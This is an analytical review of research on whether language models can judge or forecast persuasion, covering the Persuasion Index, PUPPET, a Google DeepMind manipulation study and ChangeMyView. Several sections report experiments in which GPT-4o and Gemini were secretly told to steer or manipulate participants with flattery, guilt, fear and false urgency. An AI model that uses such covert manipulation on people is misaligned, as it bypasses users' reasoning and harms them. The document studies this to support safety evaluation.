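In *Persuasion Index*, Gong, Wang and colleagues (2026) used Anthropic's data to test a simpler way of judging persuasiveness. Their index uses word lists and fixed rules to count 55 features of a text, grouped into 15 dimensions such as evidence, politeness and urgency. They then fitted a logistic regression to find which features are associated with persuasion. For comparison, they asked OpenAI's GPT-4o to label each argument 1 if it was persuasive and 0 if not.

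GPT-4o answered "persuasive" for nearly all of the 777 readings in the test set. It correctly identified 98% of the readers who changed their view, but only 33% of its "persuasive" verdicts were right, and its overall accuracy was also 33%. These figures imply that it answered "not persuasive" only about eight times and was wrong in about half of those cases, so its kappa was about zero. The index was 53% accurate, with a kappa of about 0.06. RoBERTa, a small language model that Gong and colleagues trained on the data, averaged 54% accuracy over ten runs. Always answering "not persuasive" would have been 67% accurate, which is higher than all three.

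This result is weaker evidence about GPT-4o than it seems. GPT-4o was asked whether the text was persuasive, without being told about the reader, the reader's starting view or how large a shift would count. Gong and colleagues counted a reader as persuaded only if support rose by more than one point, but most of Anthropic's participants either didn't move or moved by exactly one. An argument that shifts its average reader by half a point is persuasive in the ordinary sense, but most of its readers would still count as unpersuaded. GPT-4o also gave almost every text the same answer, so the test can't show whether it could tell a stronger argument from a weaker one. A score from 1 to 100 would have been more informative.

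The test also concerns individual readers, whose responses depend heavily on their initial views. Of the participants who began in the strongest agreement with a claim, and so had no room to agree more strongly, 97% stayed there. Of those who began in the strongest disagreement, 74% didn't move. Gong and colleagues removed both groups, but differences among the remaining readers still limit what any judge can predict from the text alone. The index and RoBERTa did badly despite having one advantage. The researchers split the data by reading rather than by argument, so the same argument could appear in both the training data and the test data with different readers.

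The index is more useful for comparing what people find convincing with what changes their views. Gong and colleagues also applied it to UKPConvArg1, a dataset in which crowd workers chose the more convincing of two short arguments from online debates. The table shows how strongly some of the index's dimensions predicted the outcome in each dataset. A positive number means that arguments scoring higher on that dimension tended to be more persuasive.

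| Dimension of the text | Which argument people found more convincing | Whether a reader's view changed |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence | 0.49 | −0.03 |
| Logic and cohesion | 0.49 | 0.00 |
| Sentiment | 0.26 | −0.03 |
| Authority and credibility | 0.09 | 0.12 |
| Propaganda, such as loaded language and name-calling | 0.05 | −0.12 |

Signs of evidence and logical connection clearly predicted which argument people would call convincing but had no detectable relationship with attitude change. The dimensions together had a pseudo-R², a standard measure of fit, of 0.178 for the judgments and 0.009 for attitude change. GPT-4o's results had the same pattern, and it picked the more convincing argument in 86% of the pairs.

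Some of this contrast comes from differences in the data and the task. One reader's change in attitude is a much noisier measure than a crowd's choice between two texts, and arguments that five related models wrote to the same length probably differ less than posts from debate sites. Choosing between two texts is also easier than answering yes or no about one. But the pattern fits the earlier research on perceived effectiveness, and it suggests that a model judge might go wrong by learning what people call a good argument. Such a judge will rate arguments higher for evidence and clear logic, which may make little difference to how many people change their minds when the arguments are like Anthropic's.

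### Messages from 24 models

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of a Log Scaling Law for Political Persuasion*, ran a much larger experiment in the same spring. In it, 24 models each wrote three messages on each of ten American political issues, 720 in all. The smallest model had 70 million parameters (the adjustable numbers learned in training), and the largest were GPT-4-Turbo and Claude 3 Opus. The participants, 25,982 American adults, read a message by a model, a message by a person or nothing, and only afterwards gave their view on a scale from 0 to 100.

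A message from a model of average size shifted people's attitudes by 5.8 points. Larger models were more persuasive, but with steeply diminishing returns. Each doubling in size added about 0.9 points, and neither of the two largest models was significantly more persuasive than one with seven billion parameters.

To find out why model size helped at all, the researchers measured each message's length, readability, variety of vocabulary, and use of moral and emotional language. They also gave each message one point for being legible, one for staying on topic and one for arguing for the correct side. Two researchers scored 200 messages by hand and agreed on 97% of the scores, and a third settled the rest. GPT-4's scores matched these human scores 96% of the time, so the researchers used it to score every message.

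This three-point "task completion" score was the only feature that reliably predicted how persuasive a model was. Models that averaged two points or less did not persuade at all, and after the researchers adjusted for the score, model size no longer had a significant effect. They had not planned this analysis, and they warn that another factor could explain the pattern because they did not assign size or task completion at random. Task completion is still a plausible explanation, because a message that is off topic or argues for the wrong side is unlikely to persuade anyone.

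In this experiment, a model's scores did track measured attitude change. But GPT-4 was checking for failures that any careful reader would spot, not rating persuasiveness, and its answers had matched people's on those questions. The check also stops being useful once every message passes. GPT-4-Turbo and Claude 3 Opus already had perfect scores in 2024, so task completion could not have distinguished between their messages, and an evaluator comparing today's models faces the same problem.

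The same experiment suggests how much Anthropic's arguments may have differed in their effects. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that the true effects of messages on the same issue, by models of the same size, had a standard deviation of 3.4 points, about 60% of the average effect. If that proportion held for Anthropic's arguments, with an average effect of half a point, the standard deviation of their true effects would be about 0.3 points and the noise ceiling about 0.54.

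Even with nearly 26,000 participants, noise would limit a judge's correlation with the effects of single messages. The researchers assigned equal numbers of people to four size classes that held different numbers of models, so each message had about 12 readers if it came from one of the smallest models and about 81 if it came from one of the largest. If attitudes had a standard deviation of 27 points, as in the study of chatbots that disclose their intent to persuade, the ceiling on the correlation would be about 0.40 for the smallest models' messages and 0.75 for the largest models'. Hackenburg and colleagues have published all the messages, and those by the largest models would make a reasonable test for a judge, though there are only 60 of them.

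### Forecasting experiments instead of rating texts

Model predictions have done far better across whole collections of experiments. *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, by Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues, covered 70 preregistered survey experiments on nationally representative American samples, with 476 measured effects and 105,165 participants. The researchers asked GPT-4 to answer the survey questions as a range of Americans would after seeing each experiment's materials. The predicted effect was the difference between the simulated answers in two conditions. Predicted and measured effects had a correlation of 0.85, which was at least as good as people's forecasts. Memorized results are unlikely to explain all of this accuracy, because GPT-4's training data ended before many of the studies appeared, according to the published version, *Large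 language models can predict results of social science experiments*.

This result weakens the idea that models lack the social reasoning to predict how people respond. GPT-4 was older than most of the judges discussed so far, and it acted as a simulated reader, much like the models in Anthropic's failed attempt. One difference is that Hewitt and colleagues simulated a whole sample of people, whereas Anthropic seems to have asked for the model's own view.

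The human data were also less noisy than Anthropic's. A correlation of 0.85 is likely only if the noise ceiling is at least that high. This requires a reliability of at least 0.72, which would mean that most of the variation among the 476 effects was real. Anthropic had three readers per argument, so the reliability of its data was probably less than half as high.

But the two tasks also differ. The collection covers many subjects and kinds of treatment, so a model can achieve a high correlation by distinguishing experiments that produce large effects from those that produce almost none, even if it can't predict which of two competent arguments for the same claim will work better. Testing that ability would require a separate correlation calculated only among messages with the same aim.

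Such a test needs many readers because the differences are small. In *LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues*, messages by GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 typically moved people by two to four points out of 100 compared with a control text. Suppose one message moves people by two points and another by four. If attitudes are measured only after reading and have a standard deviation of 27 points, an experimenter would need about 2,900 readers for each message to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

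## Experiments with conversations

Thousands of people can read the same written message, but no two people have the same conversation with a chatbot, because its replies depend on what each person says. To check a language model's persuasiveness ratings of conversations, researchers must therefore compare each rating with one person's attitude change.

Two studies from 2026 made this comparison differently. One collected both persuasiveness ratings and forecasts of change for the same conversations. The other, from Google DeepMind, counted manipulative cues, such as appeals to fear or guilt, and measured what people believed and did afterwards.

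### Advice with a hidden motive

In *The Hidden Puppet Master*, Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026) had 1,035 people talk to GPT-4o about a practical question of their choice, such as whether to start investing. The questions concerned careers, money, privacy, health or relationships. Before and after a conversation of five to ten exchanges, participants rated from 0 to 100 how strongly they believed a related statement. For the investing question, the statement was that investing more money is generally beneficial, even in high-risk investments. The researchers call the dataset PUPPET.

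In four of the six conditions, GPT-4o had secret instructions to steer the participant towards a goal. The goal was harmful in two of these conditions. In the other two it was benign, such as encouraging healthy ways of coping with stress. At each turn, GPT-4o could use one tactic or none from a short list that included flattery, guilt and false scarcity. In the remaining two conditions, GPT-4o was instructed to give balanced advice and let the participant decide. In half of the six conditions, GPT-4o also received a profile of the participant's background, values and personality so that it could tailor its replies. The researchers revealed the deception to everyone at the end.

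Belief in the statement rose by 3.3 points on average, but individual changes had a median near zero and a standard deviation of about 22 points. *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (Moore, Goodman and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern when people reported their belief after every message from GPT-5. About half of the participants barely changed their belief, while the rest changed theirs a lot early on and then partly reverted.

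### Ratings of whole conversations

Shen and colleagues then used prompts from earlier research to have GPT-4o score all 1,035 conversations. One prompt asked for an overall persuasiveness rating from 1 to 5, and the others asked about honesty, fairness or manipulation. The table shows how each score correlated with the size of the participant's change in belief, regardless of its direction.

| What GPT-4o scored | Correlation with the size of the change |
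|---|---|
| Overall persuasiveness | 0.137 |
| Use of any listed persuasion strategy | −0.023 |
| Truthfulness | 0.004 |
| Authenticity | −0.049 |
| Fairness | 0.018 |
| Deception | 0.007 |
| Manipulation, with a method from research on courtroom dialogue | 0.039 |
| Manipulation, with a method from research on everyday conversations | −0.022 |

Only the overall rating had a statistically significant correlation, and it accounts for about 2% of the variation in how much people's attitudes changed. A small sample can't explain the other results. With 1,035 conversations, the standard error of a correlation near zero is about 0.03, so the true correlations for the detectors of deception and manipulation are very unlikely to be above 0.1. Shen and colleagues point out that these detectors may still be good at their own task of recognising manipulative language.

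However, the size of the change is an odd outcome for testing a persuasiveness rating. A conversation that moves someone 20 points away from the adviser's goal counts as much as one that moves them 20 points towards it. The rating's correlation with signed change, where a rise in belief is positive and a fall is negative, was only 0.095.

The signed change may not be the right outcome measure either, because some advisers probably wanted belief to fall. One statement was that AI can provide emotional or mental health support. An adviser with the benign goal of making a lonely person less dependent on chatbots would succeed by lowering belief in that statement, and a judge that correctly called the conversation persuasive would then appear to be wrong. The best measure would be movement towards the adviser's goal, calculated only for the four conditions in which the adviser had one.

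GPT-4o was also judging its own conversations, which could have inflated its ratings if models overrate their own arguments, as Anthropic suspected. It is a 2024 model, so newer models might be better judges.

Moore and colleagues had a newer model, GPT-5.1, score the persuader's messages for appeals to logic, emotion and authority. After they adjusted for starting belief, appeals to logic and emotion had no clear relationship with belief change, and appeals to authority were associated with slightly less belief change. That analysis had only 32 participants, but 750 debates from an earlier study showed the same pattern. Scores for particular tactics seem to predict belief change poorly even when a stronger model assigns them.

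### Forecasts of each person's final belief

In their second test, Shen and colleagues had four models directly predict each participant's final rating from the conversation, the belief statement and the starting rating. They subtracted the starting rating from the prediction to get a predicted change, which they compared with the actual change.

The table gives two measures of error. The root-mean-square error squares the errors before averaging them and then takes the square root, so large errors count for more. The average error is the mean distance between the forecast and the true value.

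| Forecaster | Correlation with actual change | Root-mean-square error (points) | Average error (points) | Average predicted change (actual: 3.3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.46 | 20.0 | 14.3 | 2.0 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.41 | 21.3 | 15.9 | 5.5 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.44 | 21.9 | 16.6 | 6.1 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 0.38 | 21.3 | 15.6 | 3.2 |

These correlations are far higher than the rating's 0.095, and Shen and colleagues conclude that the models have a moderate but real ability to predict belief change. Adding the participant's profile raised DeepSeek's correlation only from 0.38 to 0.42 and left the others almost unchanged.

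The models' errors are less impressive. Participants' beliefs moved by an average of 15.7 points in one direction or the other, so a forecaster who always predicted no change would have an average error of 15.7. GPT-4o's average error was 1.4 points lower, DeepSeek's was about equal, and Gemini's and Llama's were slightly higher. All four models had a lower root-mean-square error than the forecaster, whose error would be about 22.6 on that measure.

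An evaluator who wants to know how persuasive an adviser is overall would care most about the average predicted change, and the forecasters' averages differed by a factor of three. Llama's forecasts averaged almost twice the attitude change that GPT-4o actually produced, while GPT-4o's own forecasts averaged about 40% less than it produced.

Accuracy also seemed to vary between conditions. GPT-4o's correlation reached 0.54 for tailored advice with a harmful goal, while all four models had their lowest correlations, 0.18 to 0.34, for tailored advice with a benign goal. Shen and colleagues suggest that the effect of manipulation is easier to predict when the manipulation is more overt. However, each condition had only about 170 conversations, and chance alone would likely produce some gap between the best and worst of six conditions. For three of the four models, the size of the errors did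 not differ significantly between conditions.

### How much starting beliefs predict

The forecasters had access to each participant's starting belief, which the rating prompts did not use. This could explain most of their advantage, because starting belief predicts change even without any information about the conversation.

People who give extreme ratings tend to give more moderate ones the next time. Someone who rates their agreement at 95 out of 100 may have overstated their real view, and will probably give a slightly lower rating the second time whatever happens in between. They also have only five points of room to rise. Persuasion may also work better on people who start out opposed, since they have more to learn from the other side. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) found that AI's advantage over human persuaders was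 8.7 points for people with fairly low starting agreement and 3.7 points for people with fairly high agreement, but notes that the second group had less room to move.

The size of the effect follows from the definition of a change. In this illustrative example, X is a person's starting rating, Y is their final rating and D = Y − X is the change. Suppose both ratings have a standard deviation of 25 points and correlate at 0.6. The variance of the change is

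var(D) = 25² + 25² − 2 × 0.6 × 25 × 25 = 500

so its standard deviation is about 22.4 points. The covariance of the starting rating with the change is

cov(X, D) = 0.6 × 25 × 25 − 25² = −250

and dividing by the two standard deviations gives

corr(X, D) = −250 / (25 × 22.4) = −0.45

A forecaster could predict, without reading any of the conversations, that everyone would move 40% of the way from their starting rating to the average rating. These forecasts would correlate with the actual changes at 0.45 and have a root-mean-square error of 20.0 points. GPT-4o read every conversation, and its forecasts had a correlation of 0.46 and an error of 20.0 points.

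An even simpler forecast is a final rating of 50 for everyone. This makes the predicted change 50 minus the starting rating, which would also correlate with the actual change at 0.45. The error would be at least 25 points, which is worse than predicting no change. So a correlation of this size isn't evidence that a forecaster can predict even how far people tend to move.

The close match with GPT-4o depends on the numbers in the example. Other combinations would also reproduce the spread of changes in PUPPET. If the starting and final ratings have the same standard deviation s, the correlation between starting rating and change is −22.4/(2s). The table shows some possibilities.

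| Standard deviation of ratings (points) | Correlation between the two ratings | Correlation of starting rating with change | Root-mean-square error of a forecast from starting rating alone (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.37 | −0.56 | 18.6 |
| 25 | 0.60 | −0.45 | 20.0 |
| 29 | 0.70 | −0.39 | 20.7 |
| 35 | 0.80 | −0.32 | 21.2 |

If the ratings were spread evenly from 0 to 100, their standard deviation would be 29. Starting belief alone would then account for about 15% of the variation in change, and GPT-4o's forecasts for 21%. The difference would have to come from the conversation or from what GPT-4o knows about the topic. The other three models would have at most a slightly higher correlation than the simple forecast, and a larger error.

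Opinions can be much more stable than in these examples. *The AI's Poker Face* (2026) studied spoken conversations with AI and found a correlation of 0.94 between a control group's opinions before and after. If PUPPET's ratings had been that stable, starting belief would correlate with change at only −0.17. But they can't have been, because changes as large as PUPPET's would then require ratings with a standard deviation of about 65 points, and the maximum on a scale from 0 to 100 is 50. Even with a standard deviation of 50, starting belief would correlate with change at −0.22.

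Shen and colleagues do not report how well starting belief alone predicts each person's change. They tested whether the forecasts' correlations differ from zero, which is too easy a test when the forecasters know where each person started. Without recruiting new participants, a researcher could predict each change from the starting rating, then check whether adding a model's forecast makes the prediction more accurate for people whose data were not used to fit it.

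The same adjustment would barely improve the persuasiveness rating's correlation with change. If the rating is unrelated to starting belief, and starting belief accounts for 20% of the variation in change, the correlation would rise from 0.095 to about 0.11. So it is still unclear whether asking for a forecast is better than asking for a rating. Once starting belief is accounted for, the forecasts might predict change somewhat better than the rating does, or hardly at all.

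The transcripts raise a separate problem because they include the participant's replies. If someone writes "that makes sense, I'll open an account tonight", a model can predict the attitude change largely from that reply. It is then detecting persuasion after it has happened. That could be useful for monitoring a chatbot that people already use, but it doesn't replace an experiment, because people still have to have the conversations.

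### One participant per conversation

The rating's low correlation with attitude change may also reflect noise. Suppose GPT-4o's conversations varied in persuasiveness with a standard deviation of five points, and the rest of the variation in attitude change came from the participants. The reliability of a single person's change would be 25/500, or 0.05, and the noise ceiling would be about 0.22. The observed correlation of 0.095 would then correspond to a true correlation of about 0.4, or about 0.2 if the standard deviation were ten points.

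Researchers could find out which is closer for written arguments by adding participants, but they cannot do this for conversations because no two people can have the same one. They could show the transcript to other people, but that would measure the effect of reading someone else's conversation. A forecaster can exceed this ceiling by using information about the participant, including their starting belief and their replies, because the ceiling applies only to a judge that scores the adviser's performance.

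The results are very different when averaged over many conversations. Hackenburg and colleagues compared AI with human persuaders, including world-champion debaters, in 18,978 conversations. Across 13 conditions, each with hundreds of conversations, the number of fact-checkable claims accounted for 89% of the variation in average persuasion, equivalent to a correlation of 0.94.

That figure is not directly comparable with the 0.095 in PUPPET, because averages over hundreds of people contain little noise and the conditions differed enormously. The AI's replies averaged 294 words, compared with 54 for elite debaters. The researchers also adjusted for starting attitudes and compared every condition with a control group that chatted about a neutral topic, so that movement towards the middle would not be counted as persuasion. PUPPET has no group that rated a statement twice without discussing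 it.

### Google DeepMind's manipulation experiments

Manipulation-detection scores were the least successful in PUPPET, but they all came from one judge and one fairly small study. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger test. The team, mostly at Google DeepMind, ran nine experiments on public policy, finance and health with 10,101 participants in the United Kingdom, the United States and India.

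Participants first gave their view on a scale from 0 to 100. In the policy experiments, they rated their support for a proposal such as letting police use live facial recognition. In finance, they divided an imaginary sum between a safe and a risky fund, and in health, they chose between two invented food supplements. About a third then read cards with one-sided information. The others talked to Gemini 3 Pro, which had a hidden goal of moving them in a particular direction. The researchers instructed the model to use manipulative cues with half of these participants. With the rest, they gave it no instruction to manipulate and told it not to deceive people or invent misinformation.

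Afterwards, participants gave their view again and decided whether to act on it. In the policy experiments, they could sign a petition and donate part of their bonus. In the finance experiments, they could stake an extra bonus on their investment strategy, and in the health experiments, they could spend their bonus on a trial of the supplement. The charities and funds were fictitious, which participants learned only at the end.

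A model judge then checked every response in the policy experiments for eight cues, including appeals to fear and guilt, false urgency, pressure to conform, and "othering and maligning" (blaming or disparaging an outside group). The judge found at least one cue in 30.3% of responses when Gemini had been told to use them and in 8.8% when it had not.

The results in the policy experiments changed little when there were more than three times as many manipulative responses. The table shows how many people changed their view in the direction that Gemini or the cards argued for. "Strengthened" covers people who started out neutral or on that side and moved at least halfway from their first rating to the end of the scale. "Flipped" covers people who started on the other side and crossed the midpoint.

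| Outcome | Gemini told to manipulate | Gemini given only the goal | Information cards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy view strengthened | 56% | 55% | 47% |
| Policy view flipped | 49% | 46% | 31% |
| Investment choice strengthened | 49% | 42% | 17% |
| Investment choice flipped | 65% | 62% | 35% |
| Supplement choice strengthened | 59% | 50% | 58% |
| Supplement choice flipped | 55% | 41% | 46% |

On policy, Gemini was clearly more persuasive than the cards, but instructing it to manipulate made no significant difference. The comparison is too imprecise to rule out a modest benefit from the instruction. The three-point gap in flipped views has a margin of error of about six points.

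In the other domains, Gemini strengthened significantly more investment choices and flipped significantly more supplement choices when it had instructions to manipulate. But the researchers had validated their judge only on policy conversations and did not use it elsewhere, so it is unknown how many more cues Gemini used in these domains. Also, only one of the two sets of instructions prohibited deception, so a difference in results between them could come from false claims that none of the eight cues covers.

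The results also varied by country, with significant differences in 22 of 24 comparisons between India and either the UK or the US. In health and policy, Indian participants were more likely to commit to action even though fewer of them strengthened their views. The policies and funds varied by country, which may explain some of these differences. Still, a judge that scores only the model's words, without information about the audience, cannot predict them.

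Effects on attitudes and behaviour can also differ within one country. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) compared 15 combinations of AI model and type of conversation, and found no correlation between their effects on attitudes and their effects on behaviour. Prompts that made a model provide more information changed more attitudes but didn't lead to more action. Earlier research on written messages had found that the messages that changed attitudes more mostly changed behaviour more too, and a correlation across 15 combinations is imprecise, so it remains unclear whether the two effects are related. But a judge that predicted attitude change well would need a separate test before anyone relied on it to predict donations or votes.

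### Cues within conversations

Akbulut and colleagues also compared conversations that contained a particular cue with those that did not. People were less likely to change their beliefs, or to act as Gemini encouraged them to, when it appealed to fear or guilt. They were more likely to change their beliefs when it maligned others or cast doubt on sources such as the news media.

These correlations are exploratory. Eight cues and four outcomes allow up to 32 tests, although the researchers left out rare cues. They did not correct for the number of tests, and they revised the results after finding an error in how they had filtered the data.

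The judge's mistakes add to the uncertainty. It was 95% accurate on clear examples labelled by experts but 57% accurate on difficult ones, mostly taken from responses that an earlier version of the judge had flagged. People find these cases difficult too. In a small sample, experts' labels agreed only slightly with the judge's (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.15) and no better than chance with ordinary raters' (−0.05). Noise in the labels would weaken the correlations, so some cues may matter more than they appear to.

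Even with perfect labels, the correlations would not show how the cues affected participants, because Gemini chose its tactics while responding to each participant. It may have used fear or guilt when someone kept resisting. Such people are less likely to change their minds anyway, so in that case appeals to fear would correlate with less change even if they helped to persuade.

Suppose that 100 participants are open to persuasion and 100 are resistant. Without an appeal to fear, 60% of the open participants and 20% of the resistant ones change their minds. An appeal to fear raises both figures by five percentage points. The model uses this appeal with 20 of the open participants and 80 of the resistant ones.

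| Participants | Conversations with fear | Changed their minds | Conversations without fear | Changed their minds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open | 20 | 13 (65%) | 80 | 48 (60%) |
| Resistant | 80 | 20 (25%) | 20 | 4 (20%) |
| All | 100 | 33 (33%) | 100 | 52 (52%) |

Fear works on both groups, but overall the people who encountered it were 19 percentage points less likely to change their minds.

The topic could create a misleading correlation in the other direction. Casting doubt on the media is an obvious tactic in a conversation about public funding for broadcasters, which was one of the American policies. If people have weaker views on broadcasting than on facial recognition, the tactic will correlate with more attitude change whether or not it persuades anyone. Longer conversations also give the model more chances to use any cue, and participants may keep talking because they are interested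 or because they disagree.

Random assignment prevents participants' reactions from determining which persuasion tactic they face. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* randomly assigned the model one of eight persuasion strategies before each conversation, so resistant people were as likely to encounter one strategy as another. In a similar experiment, researchers could randomly assign a model to use fear in some conversations and avoid it in others. This would measure the effect of the instruction, including any other changes it causes in what the model says.

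### Why Google DeepMind measures both cues and outcomes

Akbulut and colleagues found little support for the idea that developers could estimate a model's influence before release by counting cues instead of running an experiment, because cues did not predict belief change well. They still recommend counting cues, for reasons other than prediction.

They regard manipulation as harmful even when it fails, because it is an attempt to bypass a person's ability to reason. An adviser who invents a deadline to rush someone into a decision has wronged that person even if they ignore the deadline. A developer can also observe a model's tactics before release, without exposing anyone to serious harm.

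When a language model played the participant, the judge found cues in 64.5% of Gemini's responses when Gemini was instructed to manipulate and 22.3% when it was not. Both rates were more than twice those in conversations with people. The researchers think the simulated participants behaved differently from real ones, so a developer who relies on simulations may overestimate how often a model will manipulate its users.

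Outcomes need to be measured separately because a model can change beliefs while using few detectable cues. In the policy experiments, more than 90% of Gemini's responses contained no such cues when it was given only a goal, yet it flipped almost as many views as when it was told to manipulate. Training a model to stop appealing to guilt might therefore make its persuasion more honest without weakening it, and could even make the model more persuasive if guilt puts people off.

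## Changes of view observed in online debates

The people in the experiments described so far knew they were taking part in research, and most of them read or talked about topics someone else had chosen. On the Reddit forum ChangeMyView, people post opinions they already hold and say publicly when somebody has changed their mind. Researchers can therefore test model judges against thousands of recorded changes of view without running an experiment.

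### How deltas work

A user posts an opinion with at least 500 characters of explanation, and other users argue against it. If a reply changes the poster's view, even partly, the poster responds with a delta (Δ) and explains what changed. For *Winning Arguments* (2016), Tan, Niculae and colleagues collected more than 20,000 discussions from between January 2013 and August 2015. Much of the later research uses their collection.

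The forum's main advantage is that several people try to change the same person's mind about the same opinion, so a researcher can compare a reply that won a delta with a reply to the same post that didn't.

A delta is a weaker measure than a change between two ratings because it depends on posters noticing that their view has changed and saying so. Half of the people whose answers shifted in Jordan and colleagues' experiments reported no change. *Changing Views* (2019) points out that a persuaded poster may never comment, in which case outsiders can't tell that the poster was persuaded. A delta also doesn't show how far the view moved.

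Posters are also unusual, because the forum asks them to accept that they may be wrong. Arguments that work on them may fail with people who never asked for a debate. Even these volunteers are hard to persuade. Tan and colleagues found that about 70% of the busier discussions ended without a delta.

### Eight models and 3,016 pairs of replies

Chen, Chen and Li (2026), in *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?*, started with 2,262 posts on which at least one reply had won a delta without further discussion. They paired each successful reply with a random unsuccessful reply to the same post, which gave 3,016 pairs. They then showed eight models the post and one reply at a time, told each model that it had written the post, and asked whether the reply had changed its view.

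Cohen's kappa between the models' verdicts and the deltas ranged from 0.079 for GPT-4o-mini to 0.178 for GPT-5.5. Half of the replies had won a delta, so chance agreement is 50% however often a model answers yes, and these kappas correspond to 54% to 59% accuracy. With 6,032 replies, the standard error is about 0.6 percentage points, so all eight models did better than chance, but only slightly.

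The models made very different mistakes. Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite marked itself as persuaded by 84% of the successful replies and 75% of the unsuccessful ones. For GLM-4.7, the figures were much lower, at 38% and 27%.

A yes-or-no verdict combines two things: how well a model distinguishes the replies and how readily it says yes. To separate them, suppose that each model has an underlying score for every reply, that the scores of successful and unsuccessful replies follow two bell curves of equal width, and that the model says yes above some cut-off. The distance between the curves, in standard deviations, is

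d = z(share of successful replies accepted) − z(share of unsuccessful replies accepted)

where z converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve. The AUC is the share of the standard bell curve that lies below d/√2. For Gemini, d is 0.99 − 0.68 = 0.31, and for GLM it is −0.30 + 0.62 = 0.32. Both give an AUC of about 0.59. The two models were equally good at telling the replies apart and differed only in where they put the cut-off. By the same calculation, the AUC is about 0.56 for GPT-4o-mini and 0.63 for GPT-5.5, so asking for scores instead of verdicts would probably have improved the results only slightly.

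Asking the model to choose between the two replies in each pair might have been a fairer test. Some posters are easier to persuade than others, and a model that detects this will tend to predict success for both replies or failure for both. That can't improve its accuracy here, because every pair contains one success and one failure.

Every pair of models agreed with each other more than any model agreed with the deltas, with kappas between models ranging from 0.190 to 0.548. Chen and colleagues take this as a sign that models share a way of judging that differs from people's. That may be true, but models would agree more with each other in any case because they are all given only the same text, while a poster's decision to award a delta also depends on things outside the text, such as what the poster already knew.

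### What people and models reward

Chen and colleagues then examined which features of a text predicted a delta and which predicted a yes from the models. In the table, an odds ratio above 1 means that a delta or a yes was more likely when a text had more of the feature, after adjustment for the other features.

| Feature | Odds ratio for people | Odds ratio for models |
|---|---|---|
| Longer reply | 1.46 | 1.36 |
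| Link in the reply | 1.16 | 1.11 |
| Reply shares fewer words with the original post | 1.15 | 0.91 |
| Definitive words in the reply, such as "certainly" | 1.07 | 1.01 (not significant) |
| Lists or bullet points in the reply | 1.06 (not significant) | 1.05 |
| "We" and "our" in the reply | 1.03 (not significant) | 0.90 |
| Longer original post | 0.95 | 0.83 |
| "I" and "my" in the original post | 0.99 (not significant) | 1.16 |

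Reply length was the strongest predictor of success with both people and models, and it predicted success with people at least as well as with models, so a judge that favours longer replies on this forum is not necessarily wrong. Tan and colleagues found that choosing the longer opening reply identified the successful one in 60% of their pairs, close to what the best of Chen and colleagues' models achieved on a somewhat harder task. Some of the advantage of length in the newer study may come from very short replies, such as clarifying questions. Tan and colleagues removed replies of under 50 words, while Chen and colleagues mention no such limit.

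The clearest disagreement was over replies whose vocabulary differed more from the original post, which changed people's views more often but received lower ratings from models. Tan and colleagues had already found that successful replies shared fewer content words with the post, and measures of overlap between the two texts identified the successful reply in 65% of their pairs. A likely explanation is that posters have already considered the points in their own post, so they learn little from a reply that stays close to it. Models may instead treat that closeness as a sign of relevance.

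Two of the other differences are less convincing. Chen and colleagues conclude that models respond more to formatting than people do, but the odds ratios for models and people are almost identical. The models' ratio probably reached significance only because the analysis pooled the verdicts of eight models.

The last two rows of the table do not allow a fair comparison between people and models. Each post contributes equal numbers of successful and unsuccessful replies, so features of the post can't distinguish the two groups. Without the adjustment for features of the reply, people's odds ratios in these rows would be exactly 1. The models' ratios can differ from 1 because a model can rate both replies to a post as persuasive. Models are less likely to rate a reply as persuasive when the post is long, but the data can't show whether people are also harder to persuade in that case.

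### Emotion and credibility

GPT-5.1, which was not one of the eight judges, labelled each reply for appeals to logic, emotion and credibility. Replies that appealed only to emotion won a delta 42% of the time, but the models accepted 24% of them on average. There were only about 60 such replies, or 1% of the sample, so the 42% figure has a margin of error of about 12 points. The gap between people and models is probably real, but its size is uncertain.

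Models seemed to give more weight than people did to credibility, such as personal experience or expert opinion. Replies that combined all three kinds of appeal succeeded 57% of the time with people and 66% with models, based on about 900 replies. Part of this gap may reflect a general tendency of the models to rate replies as successful, because the overall success rate was set at 50% for people but not for models. Replies that relied on credibility alone succeeded about 30% of the time with both, though there were only about 13 of them.

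Agreement between models and people did not depend on whether the post made a claim about facts, values or policy.

### Playing the poster or observing

Chen and colleagues repeated the test, changing only the model's role from poster to outside observer. Each model now predicted whether the reply had changed the poster's view. All eight answered yes less often than before. Gemini had answered yes for most replies as the poster, but as an observer it did so for only 24% of the successful replies and 17% of the unsuccessful ones. Its answers in the two roles matched for just 41% of the replies, yet its accuracy fell only from 54% to 53%.

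Chen and colleagues suggest that a model playing the poster concedes because the argument is addressed to it. This resembles Anthropic's suggestion that models agree too readily with what they read. But a model playing an observer also has good reason to answer no. *The language of opinion change on social media* (2022) reports that only 38,165 of 3.7 million comments on the forum's social and political posts, about 1%, received a delta. A model using this base rate should predict that almost every reply will fail, and the prompt did not mention that half of these replies had succeeded.

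Most features of the text affected the observers' verdicts in a way that was closer to their effect on people's. The largest shift toward people's verdicts was for the length of the original post, where the comparison with people means little. The effect of reply length moved further from that seen in people. An evaluator who uses yes-or-no verdicts should therefore expect the wording of the role to change how many texts the model counts as persuasive, but to have little effect on which ones it can correctly identify.

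### A judge with an AUC of 0.96

A second paper, *Ψ-Bench* (Han, Du and colleagues, 2026), seems to contradict these results. It introduces a benchmark in which models try to influence simulated people. The judge, DeepSeek-V3.2, scores each dialogue from 1 to 9 on quality, how well the persuader adapts to the other person, and persuasive effect. To validate the judge, the researchers had it score real dialogues from ChangeMyView and compared the scores with the deltas. The AUC was 0.96 for effect, 0.77 for quality and 0.75 for adaptation. The researchers conclude that the judge reliably captures human judgments.

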